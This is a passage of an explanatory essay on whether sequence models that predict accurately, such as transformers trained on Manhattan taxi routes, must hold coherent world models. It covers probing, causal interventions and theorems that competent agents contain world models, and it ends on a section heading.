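# Sequence models that predict well with incoherent world models, and what they show about whether competence requires a world model

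## What it means for a predictor to have a world model

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. It can be right almost every time and still produce outputs that, taken together, describe an impossible world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained sequence models on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, meaning that a street did leave that corner in that direction. The researchers then tried to draw a street map that fit the routes one model generated. The map had streets with physically impossible orientations, such as one labelled "north-west" that headed east, and others that could only exist as flyovers above their neighbours.

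This matters because people usually treat good prediction as evidence that a network has learned something about the world behind its data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network which predicts the next word accurately "is learning a world model". *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, an essay on the dispute, contrasts his remark with the opposite view that such networks succeed by approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical version of the claim, that any agent which does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. The Manhattan result seems to undermine such claims, but whether it does depends on what "world model" means and what counts as doing well.

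### Tokens, states and automata

Researchers call the items in a sequence tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one; in the taxi models, most tokens are compass directions such as N or SW. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. The algorithm repeats this over millions of sequences, and the model is never given a map.

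These networks are transformers, the design behind large language models such as GPT-4. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list for every position using the lists for earlier positions, so the numbers for the latest turn can carry information about the whole ride. The final layer outputs the probabilities. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Anything the network tracks during a particular ride, such as the taxi's location, has to be in the activations, while anything it has learned about Manhattan in general has to be in the parameters.

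A state is the set of facts about the world at a given moment that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the position on the board and whose turn it is. For a taxi that can take any route, it is the corner where the taxi is, regardless of how the taxi got there.

Take a town with three corners and three two-way streets. B lies east of A, C lies north of B, and a diagonal street joins A to C. Six moves appear in the town's directions, and each corner permits two of them:

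| Corner | E | W | N | S | NE | SW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | to B | illegal | illegal | illegal | to C | illegal |
| B | illegal | to A | to C | illegal | illegal | illegal |
| C | illegal | illegal | illegal | to B | illegal | to A |

This is a finite automaton, a world with finitely many states. In each state, an action either leads to one definite next state or is illegal. The automaton consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a transition rule T. Here T(A, E) = B and T(B, N) = C, while T(A, N) is illegal. The Manhattan street network and Othello are also finite automata, with larger transition tables. Such worlds suit experiments because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. "We needed test beds where we know what the world model is," Vafa said in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*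 (2024).

### Three things that go by the name

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber built something like this. One large network learned a compressed representation of a simulated environment and how it changes over time, and a small controller then learned to act with that network's help. Nobody designs such a component into a sequence model, so the question is whether one has formed anyway. This is hard to discuss clearly because the concept is still loosely defined, as Zhu notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). For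 predictors, much of the confusion comes from conflating three things.

The least demanding sense of having a world model is having a readable representation of the current state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this formally. Let z be the network's activations after it has processed the moves so far. The network represents the state if some simple function g recovers it from z, so that g(z) = C whenever the taxi is at C. "Simple" usually means linear, so that g is a weighted sum of the activations. This restriction matters because a complicated enough g could compute the corner from the raw list of moves with no help from the network. The definition also excludes two trivial cases. In the first, an equally simple function could recover the state from the input alone, so the network did not have to learn it. In the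 second, the output already contains the state, as it would in a network whose whole task was to name the corner, so it is unsurprising to find the state one step before the output.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave out how actions change states. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes this as S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), which makes the next state a function of the present state and the action. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* relays a helpful comparison from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. Showing where the planets will be tomorrow takes an orrery, a model with moving parts, and working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier takes a gravitational simulator.

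A network could represent the state correctly while containing very little information about transitions. For example, it might only add up displacements, so that one step east and one step north from A gives C. It would have the right corner on every legal ride, but it would contain nothing about which streets exist. It would add a step north from A in the same way, even though the town has no corner there. A world model in the full sense represents both the states and how actions change them.

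Vafa and colleagues drew something different, an implied world model, which is the set of states and transitions that a model's outputs imply, whatever happens inside it. It depends only on which continuations the model allows. In the three-corner town, the rides "E, N" and "NE" both go from A to C, so a sound model allows S and SW after either. If a model allowed S and SW after "E, N" but only S after "NE", its outputs would imply a town with two different corners where the real one has C. An implied world model is incoherent when it splits one state into several, as in this example, merges several into one, or allows transitions that cannot happen.

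A system's outputs can imply a coherent world even when the system has no world model. Li and colleagues mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a look-up table with one entry for every sequence of moves. The program never makes a mistake, so it would pass a test that checks only outputs, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

Conversely, a network might have an accurate street map but keep losing track of its position, so that at one corner it offers the moves that belong to another. Its routes would then look as if they came from a garbled map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) raise this objection to the usual interpretation of the taxi models. They argue that a map reconstructed from outputs cannot show whether the network has an inaccurate map or misuses an accurate one. Distinguishing the two requires looking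 inside the network.

### Probes and interventions

The usual first step is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. For the three-corner town, a researcher would record the activations z on thousands of rides, label each record with the corner where the taxi was, and fit the probe to these pairs. A linear probe computes Wz + b, where W and b are learned, which gives a score for each corner, and it picks the corner with the highest score. If it predicts well on rides it was not fitted to, the activations contain the taxi's position in a form that a linear function can extract.

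Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews how probing can mislead. A flexible probe may simply memorise the labels. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher replaces the true labels with random ones and fits the probe again. If the probe also scores well on the random labels, its score on the true ones reflects the probe more than the network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on the control.

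Better probes do not solve the other difficulty, which is that a network may contain a fact and never use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network that shows this. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero, so the partial sum in the first unit has no effect on it. A probe on the first unit will still recover i + j perfectly for every input, which could mislead someone into concluding that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a reason to expect unused facts in large networks too, which is that later layers never access some of the information left over from earlier processing.

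A causal intervention directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher edits the activations and checks whether the output changes to match the edit. Geiger and colleagues run a network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activation that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers, and paste it in while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the network computes its answer from that partial sum, it will add 9 and 3 and output 12. The tiny network above would still output 6. For a taxi model, the researcher would overwrite "at B" with "at C" and see whether the model predicts S and SW instead of W and N.

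In trained networks the effect is rarely all-or-nothing. Li and colleagues discuss a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Alec Radford and co-workers found a single unit in it that tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the unit at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. So the network used this representation, though sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

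*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two faults that earlier researchers had found in interventions. An edit may leave traces of the old information that the network can recover, or it may damage other properties that correlate with the target. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a failed one is that it doesn't, but the successful one still needs to be compared with random edits of the same size.

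### How rules of thumb can be accurate

If a network predicts well without a world model, the usual explanation is that it relies on heuristics, narrow rules that give the right answer for some inputs, often for reasons that have little to do with the task. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to answer "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler. In its training photographs, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them.

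One such rule breaks easily. A large collection of them, which Quanta Magazine and others call a bag of heuristics, can be very accurate. The three-corner town shows how. A taxi that has just gone E is always at B, and one that has just gone N or NE is always at C. Six rules of the form "after E, offer N" therefore name a legal move every time. (In a town this small the last move happens to fix the state, so the rules are as good as a map.)

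Suppose the map also has a dead end, D, one block east of B. After E the taxi may be at B or at D, where the only legal move is W. If one eastward move in a hundred ends at D, the rule "after E, offer N" is still right 99 times out of 100. Another rule, "after E twice, offer W", is right for some of the exceptions. But a taxi that moves W, E, W, E could be shuttling between A and B or between B and D, and no rule based only on the last few moves can distinguish the two. How many errors this causes depends on how often taxis shuttle. In a real network, thousands of rules might each raise or lower the score of every possible next move, and when one is wrong, the others will usually outweigh it.

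According to Quanta, a bag of heuristics lacks robustness, whereas a system with a consistent street map could route around an obstruction that the heuristics never covered. Li and colleagues allow that many networks may combine the two, with a representation of the state that explains part of the behaviour and brittle rules that explain the rest. Quanta therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it says that today's generative systems appear to learn bags of heuristics instead of world models.

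### Counterexample, or not competent enough?

There are two ways to read a model whose predictions are nearly perfect and whose implied map is impossible.

The model may be a counterexample to the claim that competence requires a world model. It is competent by any ordinary standard, since it does what its training rewarded, even on journeys that were not in its training data. Yet its outputs do not imply a coherent world.

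Or the model may never have been competent in the sense the claim requires. Richens and colleagues define a general agent by how close it comes to the best achievable performance across a large set of goals, not by its accuracy on familiar sequences. A network that continues rides like those it was trained on has not met that standard, so a theorem about agents that do meet it does not apply to this network.

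The choice between these readings depends partly on which kind of world model the claim is about. An impossible implied map is direct evidence against a claim about implied worlds, but only indirect evidence against a claim about what the network represents inside. The choice also depends on whether the standard of competence was fixed beforehand. Someone who responds to every incoherent model by saying it wasn't really competent has made the claim untestable. The second reading is useful only if a model can meet or miss the standard on a test that doesn't already check whether its world model is coherent.

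## Theorems that say a competent agent must have a world model

Several theorems define competence without referring to a system's implied map. Each says that any system that performs well enough, across a wide enough range of conditions, must have a model of its environment. But "model" has quite different meanings in these theorems, and in the oldest, very little is needed to count as one.

### Regulators

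The oldest such theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which are devices that respond to a system's state to keep some outcome steady. They measured steadiness by the outcome's entropy, which is zero when the outcome never varies and rises as it becomes less predictable. They concluded that if a regulator does its job as well as possible and is no more complicated than it needs to be, it is isomorphic to the system, meaning roughly that the two share a structure.

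Suppose a heater has to keep a greenhouse at one temperature, and the system is the weather, which can be cold, mild or hot. An optimal heater always produces the same temperature in the same weather, because if it produced two different temperatures on mild days, it could lower the entropy of the temperature by sticking to one. If two settings give the same temperature on mild days, alternating between them is needless complexity, so the simplest optimal heater uses only one. Its setting is therefore a fixed function of the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay by John Wentworth, explains that "model" in this theorem means only such a function.

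This is a weak sense of "model". If the greenhouse is insulated well enough to stay at 20 degrees without heating, the best heater is always off, but it still qualifies as a model of the weather because a constant function is still a function. Richens and colleagues therefore reject the theorem as evidence of a world model. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) adds that the supposed model only maps states to actions, so it cannot predict the next state. The title of the 1970 paper also overstates the result, since the proof covers only the simplest good regulators. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that holds for every good regulator, using a different definition of having a model, but the model may be trivial.

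Francis and Wonham's internal model principle (1976) has a more substantial conclusion and a more demanding premise. They studied linear control systems and required the controller to keep regulating after small changes in the system it controls. For example, suppose a cruise control has to hold a car's speed on a constant slope. A fixed amount of extra throttle, tuned to the car's weight, holds the speed exactly until a passenger gets in. A controller that sets the throttle from a running total of the speed error settles at the right throttle with or without the passenger.

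The running total stays constant once the error is zero, so the controller can generate a constant signal by itself. The slope imposes the same kind of signal on the car, and in that sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance. If the road rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency. If the theorem didn't require the controller to keep working after small changes, the pre-tuned throttle would be a counterexample.

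*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) treats the internal model principle as a template for a class of results, each with its own assumptions, and examines whether cognitive scientists who posit internal models mean the same mathematical objects. The control engineer's model is narrower than a full world model. It reproduces a disturbance, but it need not represent how every available action changes the state.

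### Changed environments

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) extended robustness from small disturbances to a large family of changes. The environment is a set of variables that influence one another. A causal model of it consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. With such a model, one can predict what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable's value. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, which earns a payoff. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

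The changes are interventions that alter a variable by a rule depending only on that variable, for example by fixing its value, shifting it or flipping it. They also include mixtures, in which the experimenter applies one of several interventions at random with known probabilities. If the agent is told which change is in force and keeps its regret below δ under every such mixture, then its decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the payoff. The model is exact when δ is zero. Otherwise it may miss weak causal links, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

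The proof works by finding mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the agent earns a point for guessing the result. The experimenter announces that, with probability q, she will turn the coin to tails after it lands. The chance of heads becomes 0.7(1 − q), so an optimal agent switches its guess from heads to tails when q passes 2/7. An observer who knows nothing about the coin can watch for the switch and calculate the original chance of heads as 0.5/(1 − 2/7) = 0.7.

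Interventions also show the direction of causation. The skin-lesion classifier could rely on rulers because doctors put them beside lesions that worried them. If someone adds rulers to photographs at random, an agent that still performs well must stop treating them as evidence of malignancy, whereas it would have to keep using them if rulers caused malignancy. The training data can look identical in both cases, and only the agent's response to the change distinguishes them.

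Three further premises restrict the result:

- The decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Classification and prediction qualify, but driving a taxi does not, because each turn changes where the taxi is.
- The best decision must depend on the environment. An agent that should always do the same thing has nothing to reveal.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned ones, such as an environment where a variable changes how widely payoffs vary but leaves their average alone.

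Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these changes. So in this setting, being robust is equivalent to having the information in a causal model.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their theorem does apply to an agent whose actions change the state, so it is the more natural one to compare with the taxi models.

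The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with probability P, which does not change over time. A finite automaton is the special case in which every P is 0 or 1. The agent always sees the current state. The environment is connected, meaning that from any state, some sequence of actions has a nonzero chance of reaching any other.

A goal is built from sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists sub-goals in order. A composite goal consists of several such lists, and the agent has to complete only one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, which gives two lists of three sub-goals each. A goal's depth, n, is the length of its longest list.

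The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns one action. Its failure rate δ limits by what fraction its success probability may fall below the best achievable. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to achieve it at least 54% of the time. This limit applies to every composite goal up to depth n, so if the agent always fails at even one of these goals that is achievable, δ is 1.

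From the choices of any such agent, an outsider who does not know the environment can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which rules out nothing because any estimate of a true probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. The bound falls to about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Depth matters much more than a low failure rate. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the bound for the same probability is about 0.32 at depth 51.

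For deterministic transitions the bound is zero, because P(1 − P) is zero when P is 0 or 1. If a street never leads to a certain corner, a goal that requires it to do so cannot succeed, and an agent with any δ below 1 will not pick that goal over an achievable one. In street maps and board games, then, any δ below 1 is enough to recover the transitions exactly.

### How the choices reveal a probability

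The proof is a recipe for questioning the agent. Return to the town with three corners, and suppose that a taxi heading E from A reaches B with probability P = 0.7 and otherwise ends up at C because of a diversion. The outsider wants to find P. She starts the taxi at C and sets a goal with two alternatives, each tied to an opening move:

- open with S, then set off E from A ten times and reach B at most k times;
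- open with SW, then set off E from A ten times and reach B more than k times.

The taxi can always get back to A, and there is no time limit, so ten attempts are certain to happen under a sensible policy. Apart from the opening move, success depends only on how many of the ten attempts end at B. The chances follow from the binomial distribution, which also governs the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin:

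| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | SW |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | SW |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | S |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | S |

An optimal agent opens with SW for every k up to 6 and with S from 7 onwards. The outsider notes the switch at 7 and divides 7 by the ten attempts to get 0.7. She only needs to see the taxi's first move, since that shows which alternative it is pursuing.

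An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late. At k = 6, opening with S would give it 0.35/0.65, or about 54%, of the best achievable chance. An agent with δ = 0.1 needs at least 90%, so it also switches at exactly 7. An agent with δ = 0.5 needs only 50%, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It cannot switch earlier or later than that, because at k = 5 or k = 8 the wrong opening yields less than a fifth of the best chance. The estimate therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

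The general bound comes from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of successes in m attempts, and k* the smallest k for which the agent chooses "at most k". The failure rate implies that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is a half for an optimal agent and about 0.47 for δ = 0.1. So k* cannot be far into either tail. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, puts k*/m within √(P(1 − P)/(m(1 − δ))) of P. Each attempt uses two sub-goals (set off from A, arrive at B or elsewhere) and the opening move uses one, so m attempts need depth n = 2m + 1 (3 for one attempt, 21 for ten). Substituting (n − 1)/2 for m gives the bound above.

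Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that outsiders can estimate P using goals with only two lists, one asking for a run of successes and the other for a run of failures. By comparison, "at most 7 out of 10" covers 968 different orders of success and failure. If P = 0.7, three successes in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.240) are less likely. An optimal agent would therefore choose three successes over one failure, but one failure over four successes, and these two choices place P between about 0.68 and 0.72. For such goals, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n.

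### Immediate goals reveal much less

Depth is essential, as Richens and colleagues show with a second theorem about myopic agents. A myopic goal is one the agent must achieve with its next step, such as "be at C after this move". A policy can be optimal for every myopic goal and still place no bound on any transition probability.

To pursue such a goal, the agent needs to know only which action has the best chance. Suppose all the actions available in a state have identical effects. Then every choice is optimal, whether the chance of reaching C is 0.01 or 0.99. Anything an optimal myopic agent does is therefore compatible with a world like this, for any value of P. We can infer how the actions rank from the agent's choices, but not how likely any of them is to succeed. If it goes NE for the goal "be at C", for example, we learn only that no other move is more likely to get there.

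The either-or goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare chances that depend on P in different ways. As P rises, "at most 7 out of 10" becomes less likely and "more than 7" becomes more likely, so the agent's choice between them gives information about P. A myopic agent only compares actions aimed at the same immediate result.

### Agents that fail some goals completely

The agent must stay within the failure rate δ on every goal, which is a strict condition. A realistic agent may do very well on most deep goals but always fail at a few, in which case δ is 1 and the theorem gives no information. Richens and colleagues tested whether recovery still works for such agents.

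They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then questioned each agent with goals about runs of successes and failures, at depths from 10 to 600. Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, at every depth. The recovered probabilities were nevertheless fairly accurate on average:

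| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 100 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

More experienced agents could handle deeper goals at a given average failure rate, and the error fell roughly as the inverse square root of that depth, as it does in the bound. Asking the same agent deeper questions stopped reducing the error at around depth 100, probably because the agent's own knowledge of the environment was limited. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 observations of each action in each state, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

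That explanation is possible because the agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The questioning procedure had no access to the estimates, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from behaviour even when the theorem's premise fails. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent built without a model would acquire one, because every agent was designed to use one.

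*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves theorems that assume only low average regret and allow the agent to act at random and see only part of the state. The agent's goals are bets on whether certain observations would follow certain actions. An agent with low average regret on suitable bets must have a memory that distinguishes any two histories that call for different predictions, because an agent that merges them must lose some of the bets. In the version of the town with a dead end D, a taxi whose memory is the same at B and at D would lose some bets for this reason.

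The same work shows that what can be learned from an agent's behaviour depends on which bets it is offered. A bet at even odds reveals only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not, and the paper proves that such bets are not enough, in general, to recover the actual probabilities. Offering the same bet at many different odds is enough, because the odds at which the agent changes sides give the probability.

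### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation and sees the full state. Cifuentes proves that an agent that randomises its choices must also learn its environment, provided δ is below a half, even though randomised procedures often need less knowledge than deterministic ones. Either-or goals make this limit on δ necessary. The chances of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to one, so an agent that picks between them by tossing a fair coin has a failure rate of 0.5 whatever P is, and its choices reveal nothing about P. When δ is below a half, the agent must pick the likelier option more than half the time whenever the two chances are far enough apart. The bound is looser than for deterministic agents. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, it rises from about 0.11 to about 0.19.

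His extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if the agent sees nothing. A blindfolded driver who turns at random will, with probability one, eventually have set off E from A ten times, though the driver may never find out that this has happened. With no time limit, turning at random is as good as any other way of driving. The only decision that matters is the opening move, and choosing it well requires knowing P.

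This result comes from two features of the set-up. First, the goals refer to the true states rather than to what the driver sees. If they referred only to observations, a blindfolded driver could be optimal while knowing nothing about the town. Second, the goals allow unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might fail if speed mattered.

Goyal and Yadav (2026) take another approach to hidden states in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (a POMDP is an environment whose states the agent sees only partly). They assume that the environment can be reset, so that an outsider can recreate the same history and query the agent repeatedly from the same situation. Any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of which observations follow which actions. The outsider can also accept histories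 that leave the agent with nearly the same information, which adds a small, bounded error but exponentially reduces the number of samples required. The agent's model need not include the hidden states behind the observations.

### What "contains" means

When Richens and colleagues write that general agents "contain" world models, they mean that someone else could work out the approximate transition probabilities from the agent's policy. They say explicitly that this does not show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. The proof does not require a separate module that stores a map. A look-up table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, just as the tic-tac-toe table passes any test that checks only outputs.

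The recovered model is therefore a kind of implied world model. An agent's activations produce its actions, so the information must also be somewhere in the network, but it may be spread across the parameters in a form that no linear probe can read. The theorem also assumes that the list of states is given. The outsider names corners A, B and C when she sets the goals, so the agent never has to discover that the world consists of corners.

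The paper also claims that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In machine learning, "model-free" usually describes training in which the agent learns which actions succeed without a component that predicts their effects. The theorem does not rule out that such training could produce a general enough agent, but it implies that the transition probabilities could then be recovered from the agent's choices.

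Recoverability is still a stronger claim than the older one that a rational agent acts *as if* it had beliefs. Savage's representation theorem (1972 edition) fits beliefs and preferences to any set of choices that obeys certain axioms, and those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. One could even fit beliefs to an agent that acts at random. Competence ties the recovered model to the real environment. If one instead assumes that the agent is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, the same questions recover the model it acts on, whether or not that model is accurate.

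The model also contains less information than the 2024 causal model. Suppose the state includes both rain and slow traffic, which change at the same step. The transition probabilities specify how often the two occur together, which is enough for planning, but they almost never determine whether the rain slows the traffic. An agent needs to know this if it has to cope with someone intervening on the traffic. Adapting to changed environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment.

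A sceptic could object that the proof is circular because its goals do little more than test the agent on P. Cifuentes comes close to this objection when he observes that his versions of the goals are independent of everything in the world except a single probability. An agent that does well on them has shown that it can compare two functions of P, so it is hardly surprising that P can be extracted. Richens and colleagues reply in effect that the goals are simple either-or navigation tasks, that the proof needs only a small subset of them, and that other simple tasks would probably work as well. This answers the charge of circularity, since one can measure success at these tasks without looking for a world model in the agent. It does not show that P could also be extracted from an agent that succeeds at the tasks people actually set.

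The theorem is perhaps most useful in reverse. If the procedure recovers a wrong map from the answers of an agent in a deterministic world, then the agent's failure rate must be 1, and it always fails at some achievable goal. We can check this without deciding whether the agent "really" understands the town. The theorem doesn't establish whether any trained sequence model pursues goals in the required sense, but an agent that does cannot have both an incoherent map and a guaranteed minimum success rate on every goal of depth 3.

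## How to test whether a model's implied world is consistent

Richens and colleagues recover an agent's map by giving it either-or goals. A network that only continues sequences cannot take such goals, but it assigns a probability to every next token after any sequence. Vafa and colleagues use these probabilities to determine which continuations a model allows, and compare them with the legal continuations.

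### Exact recovery

Let L(q) be the set of all legal continuations from state q, however long. In the three-corner town, L(C) contains "S", "S, W", "SW, NE, S" and infinitely many others. Let M(s) be the set of continuations that the model allows after a sequence s, meaning that it gives each token in turn a probability above zero. The model *recovers* the automaton if

M(s) = L(q) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

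A model that recovers the town must allow exactly the same continuations after every ride to C, including "NE", "E, N" and "E, W, NE".

Checking this directly would mean comparing infinite sets, but Vafa and colleagues prove that checking single next tokens is enough. A model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal sequence, the tokens it gives positive probability are exactly the legal ones. Recovery implies this match because single tokens are the shortest continuations. The match also implies recovery, because a continuation is legal exactly when every step in it is legal, and the model allows it exactly when it allows every step, so agreement on each step means agreement on the whole continuation.

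This proposition does not justify the usual practice of scoring a model by how often its next token is legal, because that score checks only the top-ranked token. Suppose a model of the town gives all its probability to E at A, to N at B and to SW at C. Its prediction is legal after every ride, yet the town it implies is a one-way loop. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise warns that a model can reach 100% next-token accuracy while misrepresenting the true distribution.

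Exact recovery is also hard to achieve. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, split it into soundness (the model generates only legal sequences) and completeness (it can generate all of them). They cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that learning from samples cannot in general achieve both, even for finite automata. Roughly, a learner that sees only legal sequences cannot tell whether a missing one is illegal or just hasn't appeared yet. Soundness alone is achievable in theory. It is therefore unsurprising when a trained model falls short of exact recovery, and more useful to measure how far short it falls.

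### Nearly right is not nearly recovered

Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show why the obvious measure of distance, the share of next tokens that are wrong, fails. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows. Unlike in ordinary Connect-4, nobody wins by getting four in a row, and play continues until the grid is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and the only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column.

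A model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet it scores above 99% on the next-token measure. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of possible boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. On all of those boards, every move the model could make is legal.

The guesser does well because boards can differ without changing which moves are legal next. If no column holds more than 100 disks, any sequence of 900 moves is legal, whatever the exact counts. Nearly every board has the same seven legal columns, so a test that looks only one move ahead cannot check whether the model keeps count.

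### Interiors and boundaries

The Myhill-Nerode theorem helps determine how far ahead a test has to look. Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is legal after both or illegal after both. According to the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if sequences fall into finitely many groups of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each group.

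For any two states of the smallest automaton, there is therefore at least one continuation that is legal from only one of them. Since the legal continuations define a state, we can test for states without looking inside the model. The continuation that distinguishes two states may be long.

For two states q₁ and q₂, Vafa and colleagues define:

- the *interior*, which contains every continuation that is legal from both states;
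- the *boundary*, which contains every continuation that is legal from q₁ but not from q₂ and becomes illegal from q₂ only at its last step.

A version of the game with two columns and three rows is small enough to work out by hand. L means a drop in the left column and R means a drop in the right. The board q₁ = (1, 1) has one disk in each column, and q₂ = (2, 1) has two on the left and one on the right. Both boards allow L and R as the next move.

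From (1, 1) there is room for two more disks on the left, and from (2, 1) for only one. Both have room for two on the right. The interior therefore consists of the eight sequences with at most one L and at most two Rs: L, R, LR, RL, RR, LRR, RLR and RRL. A sequence in the boundary has to end with a second L. There are six:

LL, LRL, RLL, LRRL, RLRL, RRLL.

LLR is also legal only from (1, 1), but it isn't in the boundary because LL has already separated the two boards. (In the opposite direction, from (2, 1) to (1, 1), the boundary is empty, because anything that fits on the fuller board also fits on the emptier one.)

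The shortest sequence that separates the two boards is two moves long, so even here a test of single moves would not detect the difference. With 1,000 rows, the shortest such sequence for the same two boards is 999 drops in the left column.

### Boundary recall and boundary precision

A model has a boundary too. After a sequence s₁ that leads to q₁ and a sequence s₂ that leads to q₂, it consists of the shortest continuations that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂. If B is the true boundary and B′ is the model's, Vafa and colleagues define

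boundary recall = |B ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B|

boundary precision = |B′ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B′|

where the backslash means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model finds. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The uniform guesser allows everything after both boards, so it finds none of the six separating sequences and its recall is 0. Now take an invented model that loses count when drops in the two columns alternate, and that also makes one unrelated mistake:

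| Continuation | Legal from (1, 1) | Legal from (2, 1) | Model allows after s₁ | Model allows after s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | yes | no | yes | no |
| LRL | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RLL | yes | no | yes | no |
| RRL | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LRRL | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RLRL | yes | no | yes | yes |
| RRLL | yes | no | yes | no |

The model allows three of the six real separators, LL, RLL and RRLL, only after s₁, so its recall is 3/6. Its own boundary is LL, RLL and RRL, which leaves out RRLL because it extends RRL. RRL does not separate the real boards, so precision is 2/3. The size of the interior affects neither score, so getting easy moves right can't improve them.

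### The compression and distinction tests

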